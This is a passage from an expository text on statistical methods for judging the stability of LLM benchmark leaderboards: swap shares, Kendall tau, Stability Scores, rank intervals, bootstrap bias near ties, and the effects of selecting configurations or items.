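The formula fails when analysts count repeated attempts at an item as separate evidence. The simplest model of such attempts, the binomial, treats them as independent coin flips whose probability depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that results on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, varied more than this model predicts. This overdispersion arises if, for example, an agent fails some tasks every time and solves others of similar difficulty every time.

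Buran and Čadek describe overdispersion with a single number, κ. Their model draws an agent's chance of success on a task from a distribution around the expected value, and a smaller κ makes that distribution wider. Two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 1/(κ + 1), and the variance of the average of k attempts is 1 + (k − 1)/(κ + 1) times the binomial value. This is the design effect again, with attempts in place of items. If κ were 4, the correlation would be 0.2, and four attempts would carry as much information as 2.5 independent ones. An interval calculated as if the four attempts were independent would need to be 26 percent wider.

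The correction barely affected the order of the agents in the study, where rankings correlated at 0.995 or higher. It did affect the intervals, because standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty, which makes two agents look distinguishable when they may not be.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a different field, but it is not independent confirmation because Buran and Čadek are among its co-authors. Ten models each made four attempts to find 95 known security flaws in real software, both with and without a generated briefing on the code. Adding overdispersion to the statistical model improved its estimated log predictive score on unseen results by 155 units (standard error 21). Letting some flaws separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others brought no detectable improvement. The paper's text gets the direction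 of κ wrong, but its equations and conclusion both imply that repeated attempts are more alike than coin flips.

Averaging the attempts at each item first, as *ClawsBench* does, avoids the problem without requiring an estimate of κ. It does not protect against a disturbance that shifts a whole run at once, such as a change in the computing environment, because the items in the run then move together. The 18.6-point difference between runs of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K looks like such a shift, which only repeating the whole run can reveal.

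## Statistics for the stability of a ranking

The order of two models depends on the gap between their scores. A leaderboard of 20 models has 190 such gaps, and each draw of items produces its own ranking. Analysts use several statistics to summarize these rankings, and each omits some of the information in them.

A small invented example is enough to compute all of them by hand. Models A, B, C and D score 70, 68, 55 and 54 on a full benchmark. Five draws of its items give these rankings:

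| Draw | Ranking | Tau with the full ranking (ABCD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCD | 1 |
| 2 | ABCD | 1 |
| 3 | BACD | 0.67 |
| 4 | BACD | 0.67 |
| 5 | ABDC | 0.67 |

### How often a pair swaps

The simplest statistic covers one pair of models. Its swap share is the fraction of the K draws that put the pair in the opposite order to the full benchmark, with a tie counting as half:

swap share = (draws that reverse the pair + ½ × draws that tie it)/K

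Draws 3 and 4 reverse A and B, so that pair's swap share is 40 percent. Draw 5 reverses C and D, so its swap share is 20 percent. No draw reverses any of the other four pairs.

For X and Y the swap share is 14 percent. The standard normal distribution gives nearly the same figure from z alone, as the probability of a value below −z. The usual threshold, a z of 1.96, corresponds to a swap share of 2.5 percent. A swap share of 10 percent corresponds to a z of only 1.28, which falls short of that threshold.

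The swap share shows whether the items settle the order of one pair, but not whether the gap is large enough to matter. On a very large benchmark, a lead of 0.3 points can appear in almost every draw. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) suggests an indifference margin for such cases. The analyst decides in advance that gaps below, say, 2 points don't matter, then tests whether a gap exceeds 2 points rather than zero.

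Some leaderboards use a cruder check, which is whether the two models' score intervals overlap. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports the fraction of neighboring pairs in the ranking whose 95 percent intervals don't overlap. This is much stricter than a paired test. For models like X and Y, the intervals would separate only at a gap of about 19 points, while about 10.5 points would be significant in a paired test. A low fraction may therefore understate how many neighboring pairs the benchmark can distinguish.

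*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), an evaluation of systems that identify which meaning a word has in a text, also warns that the order of two models can be reliable even when their intervals overlap. It describes the reverse, in which the intervals don't overlap but a paired test finds no significant difference, as more common in its results. This should not happen when both use the 95 percent level, because the standard error of the gap between two models is never larger than the sum of their standard errors. A stricter threshold for the paired test could explain it.

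### Mean tau

Mean tau combines all the pairs into one number, and there are two versions of it. One compares each draw with the full benchmark:

mean tau with the full ranking = (1/K) × Σ τ(rₖ, r_full)

Here rₖ is the ranking from draw k. In the example, mean tau with the full ranking is (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.67)/5, or 0.80. Mean tau also equals 1 minus twice the average swap share, because a pair with swap share s contributes 1 − 2s. The six swap shares in the example average 10 percent, which again gives 0.80.

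The Stability Score compares the draws with one another and needs no reference ranking:

Stability Score = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ τ(rᵢ, rⱼ), summed over all pairs of draws i < j

The fraction in front is 1 divided by the number of pairs of draws, so the formula averages tau over those pairs. The five draws form ten pairs. Two pairs have identical rankings and a tau of 1. Six differ in the order of one pair of models and have a tau of 0.67. The other two, draws 3 and 5 and draws 4 and 5, differ on both AB and CD and have a tau of 0.33. The average is 0.67, which means that two random draws put a random pair of models in the same order five times out of six.

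The Stability Score is lower than mean tau with the full ranking because both draws can differ from the full ranking. If each draw reverses a pair of models with probability s, two draws agree on the pair when both keep its order or both reverse it, which has probability (1 − s)² + s². They disagree with probability 2s(1 − s). The difference between these probabilities is (1 − 2s)², the square of the pair's contribution to mean tau with the full ranking. This rule holds for many draws. With only five, it gives 0.73 instead of the actual 0.67. The table shows the effect for a leaderboard of two models.

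| z of the gap | Swap share | Mean tau with the full ranking | Stability Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 1.4 | 8% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Qian and colleagues call a Stability Score above 0.7 high, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and below 0.5 low. These cut-offs are conventions and don't correspond to a fixed risk of error. A two-model leaderboard reaches 0.7 when the gap between the models has a z-score of about 1.4, and two equally good models would show a gap that large about 16 percent of the time. A leaderboard of 50 models could pass the same cut-off even if the order of its top ten kept changing between resamples.

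A cut-off for one version of mean tau also doesn't apply to the other. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* reports a mean tau of 0.89 between the full ranking of its top ten models and their rankings in half-size draws stratified by discipline. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a typical draw reversed two or three of them. The Stability Score of the same draws would lie between 0.79 (the square of 0.89) and 0.89. The paper labels its resampling figures preliminary.

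### Easy and hard pairs

Mean tau depends heavily on which models are on the list. Suppose four models are so evenly matched that any order is equally likely in a draw. Their Stability Score is 0. Adding six much weaker models, each far from all the others, makes 45 pairs, and the draws order 39 of them the same way every time. The Stability Score rises to 39/45, or 0.87, though the order of the top four is as random as before. With 16 weak models instead of six, it would be 0.97.

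Adding weak models can also lower the score. If four well-separated models have a Stability Score of 1, adding six weak models that are all tied with one another lowers it to 0.67, even though the ranking of the top four is just as certain as before.

The Noah's Ark leaderboard has 42 models, with scores from 14 to 53 percent; guessing would score 10 percent. In the top ten, 9 of the 45 pairs of models (20 percent) are less than 2 points apart, compared with 94 of 861 pairs (11 percent) among all 42 models. Restricting tau to the top ten was the better choice, because computing it over the whole list would have roughly halved the share of close pairs and made the benchmark look more stable. But if the ten models stay fixed, tau doesn't reflect that the 11th model, which trails the tenth by less than half a point, would often take its place.

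Researchers who evaluate search engines met the same problem long ago. *A few good topics* (Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson, 2009) followed an earlier study in dropping the worst quarter of the systems before comparing rankings, leaving 96 of 129. Such choices make it hard to compare one published tau with another. *Stability of Laboratory Tests*, a slide from TREC, the search-engine evaluations that NIST organizes, gives a mean tau of 0.938 between rankings that used the same items but different people's judgments of which documents were relevant. Comparing that figure with the Stability Score of 0.59 that Qian and colleagues found for full benchmarks therefore does not show that search tests are far steadier.

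### How often the leader stays first

Many readers of a leaderboard only look at the top, but tau gives a swap there no more weight than a swap anywhere else. First-place retention is the fraction of draws in which the leader on the full benchmark comes first again:

first-place retention = (draws in which the original leader ranks first)/K

In the example, A keeps first place in three of five draws, or 60 percent. When q models tie for a place, Xu and colleagues give each of them 1/q of it, so that the shares of all models add up to 1.

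On Noah's Ark, the leader, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, kept first place in 94 percent of the half-size draws, which is only modest evidence that it outperforms the runner-up. Half-size subsamples vary about as much as full-size bootstrap samples, so losing the lead in 6 percent of them implies a z of roughly 1.6 against the runner-up. The leader's gap is 3.25 points, so the standard error of the gap would be about 2 points, and the gap would need to be nearly 4 points to reach a z of 1.96. The paper, however, puts the smallest gap the benchmark can resolve at roughly 2 points.

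Retention also depends on the number of close rivals. Each of three equally good models will come first in about a third of draws, and each of ten in about a tenth. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three models each came first in 26 to 31 percent of draws, and the other 170 models together came first in 14 percent. A retention of 30 percent would be much more worrying if the remaining 70 percent were spread over dozens of models.

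Retention also does not measure how much worse a wrong choice would be. In the example, whenever A loses first place, it loses to B, so someone who picked B instead would give up only 2 points on the full benchmark.

### A range of ranks for each model

A rank interval gives the positions that a model could plausibly hold. To construct one, Xu and colleagues first tabulate how often each model takes each rank. They then cut 10 percent of the draws from each end:

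rank interval = [Q(α/2), Q(1 − α/2)], with α = 0.20

Q(u) is the smallest rank at which the model's cumulative share of draws reaches u. In the example, A ranks first in 60 percent of draws and second in the rest, so Q(0.1) is 1, Q(0.9) is 2, and the interval is 1 to 2.

On SWE-bench Verified, the two models tied for first have rank intervals of 1 to 6. The third model's interval is 1 to 7, and the fourth's is 2 to 13. The two models tied for ninth and tenth place have intervals of 5 to 21. These intervals come from draws of 268 tasks, so they are wider than they would be with draws of all 500.

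Xu and colleagues also use the intervals to sort models into tiers. Starting with the top model, they add the next one down as long as all intervals in the tier share at least one rank, and otherwise start a new tier. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 models, whose intervals all include rank 6. It grows to 15 models with 90 percent intervals, 24 with 95 percent, and 29 with 99 percent.

The same procedure put more than one model in the top tier on 12 of 14 benchmarks. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks, the top tier contained 19 of 81 models. More tasks help but don't guarantee a single leader. WildBench, with 988 tasks, had two models in its top tier.

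Other papers construct the interval differently. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports "rank ranges", the span of positions that a system takes across bootstrap draws of its 4,861 items. The full span tends to grow with the number of draws, because more draws include rarer orderings. Xu and colleagues avoid this by trimming the ends of the span.

An interval can also come from tests on pairs of models, with no resampled rankings at all. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, test every pair in both directions and count the results. With rank 1 as the best and M models in total, the bounds for a model are:

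best rank = 1 + number of models significantly better than it

worst rank = M − number of models significantly worse than it

If two of ten models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, its rank interval is 3 to 5. Because each model is tested many times, the method uses a stricter significance threshold to limit false positives. In simulations with tied models, these intervals contained the true ranks 98 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for bootstrap intervals, which are prone to bias when models are close.

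The guarantee of a 95 percent interval for a rank applies to one model at a time. On a leaderboard of 173 models, such intervals could miss the true rank of eight or nine. A reader who wants to compare several models needs intervals that hold for all models at once, which are wider.

The width of a rank interval also depends on what counts as one observation. In their other paper, Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, with 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each of the 570,000 combinations of question and wording as a separate observation, every model's interval was a single rank. When they averaged the results within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and three of them included fourth place. When they treated the prompt wordings as the sample instead, the ranks were again nearly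 clear-cut, even with only 57 of the 100 wordings. So the uncertainty came mainly from the subjects. On the virology questions alone, hardly any model could be distinguished from the others.

Predicting a model's rank on one new subject requires another interval, because that rank can be far from the model's average rank. Neuhof and Benjamini construct it from the model's intervals for individual subjects. They sort the lower bounds and take a value near the bottom, then sort the upper bounds and take a value near the top. If the new subject resembles the old ones, the resulting interval contains the model's rank on that subject at the stated rate. The interval doesn't shrink with more subjects, because it describes how much the rank varies between subjects.

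### Error rates by size of gap

Search-engine researchers took a different approach, in which the items are queries and a system's score on a query reflects how many of the documents it returns are relevant and how high it ranks them. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, studied how often an experiment would pick the wrong system. According to teaching slides from Bilkent University, they compared nine retrieval methods on 21 sets of queries and treated two methods as tied if their scores differed by less than a set threshold. For each pair, the method that won on more query sets counted as correct, and each win for the other method counted as an error. If one method won on 15 sets, lost on four and tied on two, that would be four errors in 21 comparisons.

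The study supported the rule of thumb that an experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 are better. It also found that precision at 30, the share of relevant documents among the first 30 results, had about twice the error rate of average precision, which takes the whole ranked list into account. The study applied both scoring rules to the same queries, so a ranking's stability depends on the scoring rule as well as the choice of items.

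In that procedure the error rate still pools easy and hard pairs. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, separated them by the size of the gap. Guiver and colleagues give the steps:

1. Choose a number of queries, c.
2. Draw two random sets of c queries with no query in common. Treat one set as the truth and the other as the test.
3. Score every system on both sets.
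4. Sort the pairs of systems into 20 groups by their gap on the truth set. The first group has gaps of up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next has gaps from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on up to 0.20.
5. In each group, count the pairs and count how many of them the test set puts in the opposite order.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with 10,000 pairs of query sets, then divide the second count by the first to get an error rate for each group.
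7. Repeat everything for other values of c.

A researcher can use the resulting table to look up how often a lead of, say, 0.05 on 25 queries would reverse on 25 others. Adding weak systems has little effect on the group of small gaps, since most of the new pairs have large gaps. The two sets share no queries, so the method also avoids the overlap that makes large subsamples look stable.

Because the two sets don't overlap, each can contain at most half the queries. Voorhees and Buckley computed error rates directly for sets of up to 25 queries and extrapolated to larger sets. The rates were higher than they had expected. On SWE-bench Verified, the same method could compute error rates directly only for sets of up to 250 tasks.

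The "truth" set is as noisy as the test set. If each set has an 84 percent chance of ordering two systems correctly, the sets will disagree 27 percent of the time, and the test set will be right in half of those cases. This method's error rate is therefore higher than the 16 percent chance that a single experiment is wrong.

Grouping by gap also mixes pairs that have the same gap but different standard errors. Two versions of one system may agree on nearly every query, which makes even a small gap between them reliable, while the same gap between two unrelated systems could easily be noise. In *Information retrieval system evaluation*, Sanderson and Zobel (2005) found that a t-test, which accounts for this variation, is far more reliable than looking for a large percentage difference. They also concluded that earlier work had overestimated the error of significance tests.

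Guiver and colleagues needed a single number for each set of queries, so they weighted each reversed pair by its gap on the reference set:

weighted error rate = (sum of the gaps of the reversed pairs)/(sum of the gaps of all pairs)

In the example with A, B, C and D, the six gaps add up to 61 points. The rankings BADC and CABD each reverse two pairs, so both have a tau of 0.33 with the full ranking. BADC reverses gaps of 2 and 1 points, so its weighted error rate is 5 percent. CABD puts C above two models that beat it by 15 and 13 points, so its rate is 46 percent. The weighting suits a reader who cares about the size of mistakes. It can be too lenient for someone who wants to know which model is best, since BACD puts the wrong model first and has an error rate of only 3 percent.

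## Where resampling misjudges the stability of a ranking

Suppose X and Y would get the same score on a large enough test, but the 100 items in the actual test happened to favor Y by 18 to 12. Y then leads in 84 percent of bootstrap draws from those items and trails in 12 percent. The pair's Stability Score, which is the average agreement between two draws, is (0.84 − 0.12)², or 0.52. Two tests with new items would put X and Y in the same order only half the time, for an average tau of 0. The bootstrap draws agree more than that because they all resample the same 100 items, which favored Y.

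### What two resamples share

In a resample, the gap between two models has two parts: the gap on the full test and an extra error from the draw. Two resamples of one test have the first part in common. If the models are truly tied, that part is nothing but sampling error, and it pushes both resamples the same way. The correlation between the two gaps, ρ, then determines how often they agree:

average agreement = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

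As in tau, agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1. The formula assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve. If U and V are independent standard normal numbers, the point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Setting the first gap to U and the second to ρU + √(1 − ρ²)V gives them a correlation of ρ. The gaps have different signs when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(ρ), and the chance of this is arccos(ρ)/π. The average agreement is 1 minus twice this chance, which equals (2/π) × arcsin(ρ).

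To find ρ, let v be the variance of the gap on the full test. The gaps on two resamples have covariance v under any resampling method, because the resamples share only the full test.

- **Two bootstrap draws.** Each draw adds an error of its own with variance v, so each gap has variance 2v and ρ is v/2v, or 1/2.
- **Two subsamples.** A subsample with a fraction r of the items has a gap with variance v/r, so ρ is v divided by v/r, or r.
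- **A subsample and the full test.** The variances are v/r and v, so ρ is v/√(v²/r), or √r.

| Comparison | ρ | Average contribution of a tied pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh samples | 0 | 0 |
| Two bootstrap draws | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two 50% subsamples | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two 90% subsamples | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 50% subsample and full test | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 70% subsample and full test | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 90% subsample and full test | 0.95 | 0.80 |

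A bootstrap draw compared with the full test also gives 0.50.

These are averages over many possible tests, and a single test can give a much higher or lower value. If two models are equally good, their swap share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 50 percent. One such pair in five will have a swap share below 10 percent, and one in 20 will have a swap share below 2.5 percent. On a leaderboard of 20 equally good models, about 38 of the 190 pairs would have swap shares below 10 percent.

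First-place retention has the same bias. If the top two models are truly tied and well ahead of the rest, the observed leader keeps first place in 75 percent of bootstrap draws on average, but it would do so on only half of fresh tests. With subsamples of 90 percent of the items, it keeps first place 90 percent of the time on average.

### Floors for reported values

Each value in the table is the average tau that a list of equally good models would produce, so a tau is evidence of a real order only to the extent that it exceeds that value.

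For half-size subsamples, the floor doesn't depend on the bell curve. Split the items into two equal halves. A model's full score is the average of its two half scores, so if the halves agree on the order of two models, the full test agrees with both. If they disagree, the full test matches just one of them. Averaged over splits, this means that

tau between a half and the full test = (1 + tau between the two halves)/2

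The two halves share no items, so for tied models the average tau is 0 between the two halves' rankings and 0.50 between a half's ranking and the full test's.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* reports a tau of 0.89 for half-size draws, which by this identity implies a tau of 0.78 between two separate halves of the benchmark, each with about 450 items. The paper's taus for 50, 70 and 90 percent subsamples cover 78, 81 and 85 percent of the distance from their floors to 1, so they are close together on this scale.

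The floor also affects how to interpret the score of 0.59 that Qian and colleagues found for full benchmarks. If their draws were full-size and with replacement, the floor is 0.33. In that case, a leaderboard with 62 percent of its pairs exactly tied and the rest perfectly settled would also score 0.59, but two fresh tests of those models would have a tau of only 0.38. Real leaderboards are less extreme, but the example shows that a "moderate" score can occur even when fresh tests would agree much less.

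Overlap can also bias a comparison between two benchmarks. *BenchBrowser* ranks eight models on items its tool retrieved for a skill, and compares this with their ranking on an established test of that skill. Its baseline is the tau between the established test and a random subsample of that test, and it treats any shortfall from the baseline as a sign that the two sets of items measure different things. If the subsample is a tenth of the established test, each tied pair adds, on average, 0.20 to the baseline and nothing to the tau for the retrieved items, unless those include some from the established test. So part of the shortfall would appear even if both sets measured the same skill. Overlap can't explain the cases where the retrieved items reversed the ranking.

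### Clear gaps look less settled than they are

In the cases so far, the bias has made rankings look too stable, but when models really differ, it makes their ranking look too unstable. The table uses the normal approximation to give the expected agreement on a pair of models whose true gap is 0, 1, 2 or 3 standard errors of the gap on the full test.

| True gap in standard errors | Two fresh samples | Two bootstrap draws | Two disjoint halves |
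|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

A bootstrap draw has more sampling error than a fresh test, because it adds its own error to that of the original test. When the true gap between two models is 2 standard errors, the weaker model comes out ahead on 2 percent of fresh tests and 8 percent of bootstrap draws. The draws also share the original test's error, which makes them resemble each other, but when the gap is large the extra scatter matters more. The two effects cancel at a true gap of about 1.1 standard errors.

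A Stability Score is therefore too high when models are tightly clustered and too low when neighboring models are 2 standard errors apart. As a result, the bootstrap understates the difference in stability between a benchmark with many ties and one with many moderate gaps.

Comparing rankings from disjoint halves of a test doesn't inflate the stability score for tied pairs, but it understates the full test's stability for every other pair. The understatement is largest, about 0.24, when the true gap is 1.5 standard errors.

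### Why more items don't cure the problem

The usual justification for the bootstrap is that its answer approaches the correct one as the data grow. Statisticians call a method with this property consistent. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking*, proved that the standard bootstrap is not consistent for ranks when some of the ranked units are tied or nearly tied. (This is a different Miller from the author of *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.)

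Hall and Miller's theorem compares two distributions for the rank of one unit, such as a school or a model. The true distribution describes how the rank would vary across fresh samples of n observations, and it depends on the gaps between units, measured in standard errors. The bootstrap distribution has the same form for large n, but with the original sample's error added to each true gap. Hall and Miller model a near tie, where the gap is about as small as the standard error, by letting both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The error therefore never becomes negligible next to the gap, and the bootstrap distribution still depends on that error however large n becomes.

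They illustrate the effect with five tied units, where one unit's score comes out one standard error too high and the other four scores are exactly right. The bootstrap is biased, giving the unit with the high score an average rank of 1.95 when the correct value is 3. It is also overconfident, giving that rank a variance of 1.4 when the correct value is 2.

The bootstrap is still partly correct. If every gap is fixed and nonzero, enough data will determine the order of every pair, and the bootstrap will show this. Even with ties, it finds the right set of possible ranks (1 to 5 in the example), and only the probabilities are wrong. A benchmark with more items will therefore determine the order of pairs that differ by 2 points, but new near ties among the strongest models will bring the problem back.

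*Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022), which ranks academic journals, attributes the bootstrap's failure to the fact that ranks change in jumps. A rank counts how many units score higher, so it changes by one whenever the gap between two units' scores crosses zero. The bootstrap works well for smooth quantities such as the gap itself, but badly for ones that jump.

### Smaller resamples

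Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw fewer items with replacement: m of the n available, with m much smaller than n. This is the m-out-of-n bootstrap. It helps because the chance that a draw puts one model ahead of another is approximately

Φ(√(m/n) × (z + Z))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, z is the true gap in standard errors, and Z is the luck of the original sample. With m equal to n, luck counts in full. As m/n falls toward zero, so does the effect of luck, and the chance for a tied pair approaches one half, as it should.

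However, √(m/n) also multiplies the true gap. Hall and Miller's guarantee requires every gap to be much larger than 1/√m or much smaller than 1/√n. It doesn't cover the gaps in between, which are the ones leaderboard readers tend to argue about. With m at 30 percent of n, a tied pair contributes 0.15 to the Stability Score instead of 0.33. But a pair with a true gap of 2 standard errors contributes only 0.50, compared with 0.78 under the standard bootstrap and 0.91 with fresh samples.

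Hall and Miller tried the method on simulated data with ten units, five tied at one level and five at another, and 1,000 observations of each. Draws of 300 gave rank distributions closer to the truth than draws of 1,000. They also applied it to 75 secondary schools in New South Wales, ranked by the share of final-year exams that earned a credit. The standard bootstrap gave 95 percent intervals averaging more than 14 places wide. With draws 35.5 percent as large as the original data, the intervals were 58 percent wider, and the widest covered 81 percent of the possible ranks. The schools' true ranks are unknown, so this example can't show which intervals were right.

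The analyst also has to choose m. In theory the best value grows in proportion to √n, but the constant depends on quantities that are hard to estimate. Hall and Miller choose the m whose draws best reproduce the estimated chance of each pair's order. Before estimating those chances, they divide every observed gap by √(log n), so that small gaps count as near ties. With 500 items, the divisor is about 2.5, so a lead of 2.5 standard errors counts as a lead of one. They acknowledge that other divisors would be equally valid in theory, but they found the choice of m fairly robust. For very long lists, they suggest using m to adjust how sensitive the analysis is to near ties, and reporting results for several values.

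Xu and colleagues use an m-out-of-n bootstrap, drawing 268 tasks (500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down) from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. At that size, a tied pair contributes 0.23 to the Stability Score. The wide rank intervals at the top of that leaderboard therefore partly correct for the standard bootstrap's overconfidence about near ties, but they also make real gaps look less certain.

The theorem covers units with separate data, such as schools whose pupils sit different exams, but models on a benchmark answer the same items. For shared data, Hall and Miller recommend resampling each unit separately if the units are close to independent, as in their example of ranking thousands of genes. Most benchmarks don't meet this condition because different models' results are too strongly correlated. Resampling the same items for every model still leaves the problem with ties, because the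 argument about ρ depends only on the error in the gap.

An analyst can also avoid resampling ranks. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap methods for ranks. In its simulations, bootstrap intervals meant to hold for all units at once fell short of their stated confidence unless the units were very far apart. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, also found that simple bootstrap intervals do badly near ties. They build rank intervals from pairwise tests, as Neuhof and Benjamini do. A test on two tied units will usually find no difference, so each unit's interval includes all the ranks they could share.

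Pairwise tests also have limits when data are scarce. Bazylik and colleagues ranked Australian political parties using survey data from 2019. In Greater Melbourne, an exact test narrowed the Greens' rank to fourth place alone, while pairwise intervals based on a bootstrap of the gaps between parties ran from third to seventh. The exact test relies on each respondent naming a single party, so it doesn't apply to a response matrix, where every model answers every item.

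### After picking a winner

Near ties also distort the winner's score. Developers often try several prompts or settings for a model, keep the best and report its score with a bootstrap interval. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated this with two configurations and 500 items. They split the items at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other, then averaged over five splits. They repeated the experiment 2,000 times for each of 17 true gaps between the two configurations and counted how often a 95 percent interval contained the procedure's true average score.

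Coverage was 93.6 percent when the configurations were exactly tied. It fell to 89.8 percent, 5.2 points short of 95 percent, when the true gap was 0.20 or 0.30 on the simulation's quality scale. Those gaps correspond to about 4 and 5.5 points of accuracy, or 1.3 and 2 standard errors on the full 500 items. For gaps of 0.35 or more, coverage was close to 95 percent.

Choosing between configurations does little harm when they are exactly tied, because either gives the same score, or when the gap is large, because the same one wins every split. When the gap is moderate, the winner changes from split to split, and each wrong pick lowers the score by several points. The bootstrap in this study reweighted the items but kept the winner fixed, so it left out this source of variation and underestimated the standard deviation by up to 15 percent.

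Weighting the configurations by their scores, instead of picking one, kept coverage between 93.7 and 96.0 percent. But the interval now describes the average score a developer would get by choosing a configuration at random, with higher-scoring configurations more likely to be chosen.

Picking and scoring a winner on the same items also inflates its score, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. In another simulation, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave every configuration the same true accuracy, about 60 percent. On average, the best of three configurations scored 1.5 points too high, and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. A system with 50 configurations beat an equally good one with three configurations 94 percent of the time. Resampling the same items can't reveal this error, because the resampled scores vary around the inflated score.

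The effect can be much smaller in practice. The same researchers tuned 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, comparing six or ten configurations for each on more than 1,000 items. The winning configuration's score on those items differed from its estimated score on fresh data by 0.22 points on average.

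## Why steadier items can give a different ranking

So far we have taken a benchmark's items as given, but designers can also choose among them, usually to get a shorter test that separates models more clearly. A good choice can make a ranking much more stable, but it can also reverse the order of two models. The Stability Score doesn't detect this reversal because it doesn't depend on which model is ahead.

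### Squaring removes the sign

Take two models and a selected set of items. Let z be the gap between the models on that set divided by its paired standard error, with a plus sign if the set orders them as the reference ranking does and a minus sign if it reverses them. A bootstrap draw from the set then matches the reference order with a probability of about Φ(z), the share of a bell curve below z. If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as −1, as in tau, the average is

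agreement with the reference = Φ(z) − (1 − Φ(z)) = 2Φ(z) − 1

For a single pair of models, the Stability Score is the square of this average, because two draws that both reverse the reference order agree with each other just as two that match it do:

stability = (2Φ(z) − 1)²

A z of 2 and a z of −2 both give a stability of 0.91, but agreement is 0.95 for the first and −0.95 for the second.

On a longer leaderboard, the Stability Score averages the squares over all pairs of models, and mean tau with the reference averages the signed values. Suppose a selected set of items separates ten models so clearly that every draw gives the same ranking, but that ranking reverses 5 of the 45 pairs relative to the reference. The Stability Score is then 1, and mean tau with the reference is (40 − 5)/45, or 0.78.

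Stability limits how closely the draws can agree with a reference ranking, but high stability doesn't guarantee close agreement. The draws' mean tau with any reference can't exceed the square root of the Stability Score, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. For example, a score of 0.49 caps the mean tau at 0.70.

### Three selections from the same 100 items

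For example, model X, the larger of two models, answered 62 of 100 items correctly, and model Y answered 68. Y alone was correct on 18 items, and X alone on 12. The table compares the full test with two selections of its items, using the full-test ranking, with Y ahead, as the reference.

| Items kept | Score of X | Score of Y | z | Stability | Agreement of draws with the original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
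| All 100 | 62% | 68% | 1.10 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 82, without the 18 that only Y got right | 76% | 61% | −3.75 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 30 on which the models disagree | 40% | 60% | 1.12 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

A designer who looked only at stability would choose the 82 items. No draw from them can put Y ahead, because Y never succeeds on an item that X fails. The 30 items keep the original order and more than triple the gap, but they hardly change the stability, because the 70 omitted items gave almost no evidence about which model is better.

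Removing the 18 items a few at a time shows how the reversal comes about.

| Items removed from Y's 18 | Items only Y got right | Items only X got right | Stability | Agreement of draws with the original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 12 | 0.24 | −0.49 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 0.72 | −0.85 |
| 18 | 0 | 12 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

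As items are removed, stability falls to zero and rises only after the two models have swapped order. With 12 items removed, the pair passes the 0.7 cut-off that Qian and colleagues use for high stability, but the model ahead is the one that scores lower on the full test. A designer who compared only the first and last rows would see a large improvement in stability.

### Mislabeled items or a real strength

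Whether the 82 items give a better or a worse ranking depends on what was on the other 18. If the answer key is wrong on those items, X lost points for correct answers, and dropping the items corrects the ranking. If Y guessed the answers, dropping the items removes the effect of luck. But if Y is good at something that X is bad at, dropping the items removes the evidence of that difference.

Guessing may not fully explain why Y got 18 of the 38 items that X missed. If the items had four options each, pure guessing would have given Y only about 9 or 10 of them. The rule also removes Y's lucky answers and keeps X's, so even if all 30 disagreements were luck, X would still come out as the certain winner, with 12 wins to none.

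Flawed items are common enough to change rankings. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, after invalid questions were revised. One cause of the errors was the automatic grader, which on one question accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues looked for suspicious items in nine benchmarks by checking how results on each item correlated with results on the others. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items from each benchmark. The highest share with real flaws on any benchmark was 84 percent.

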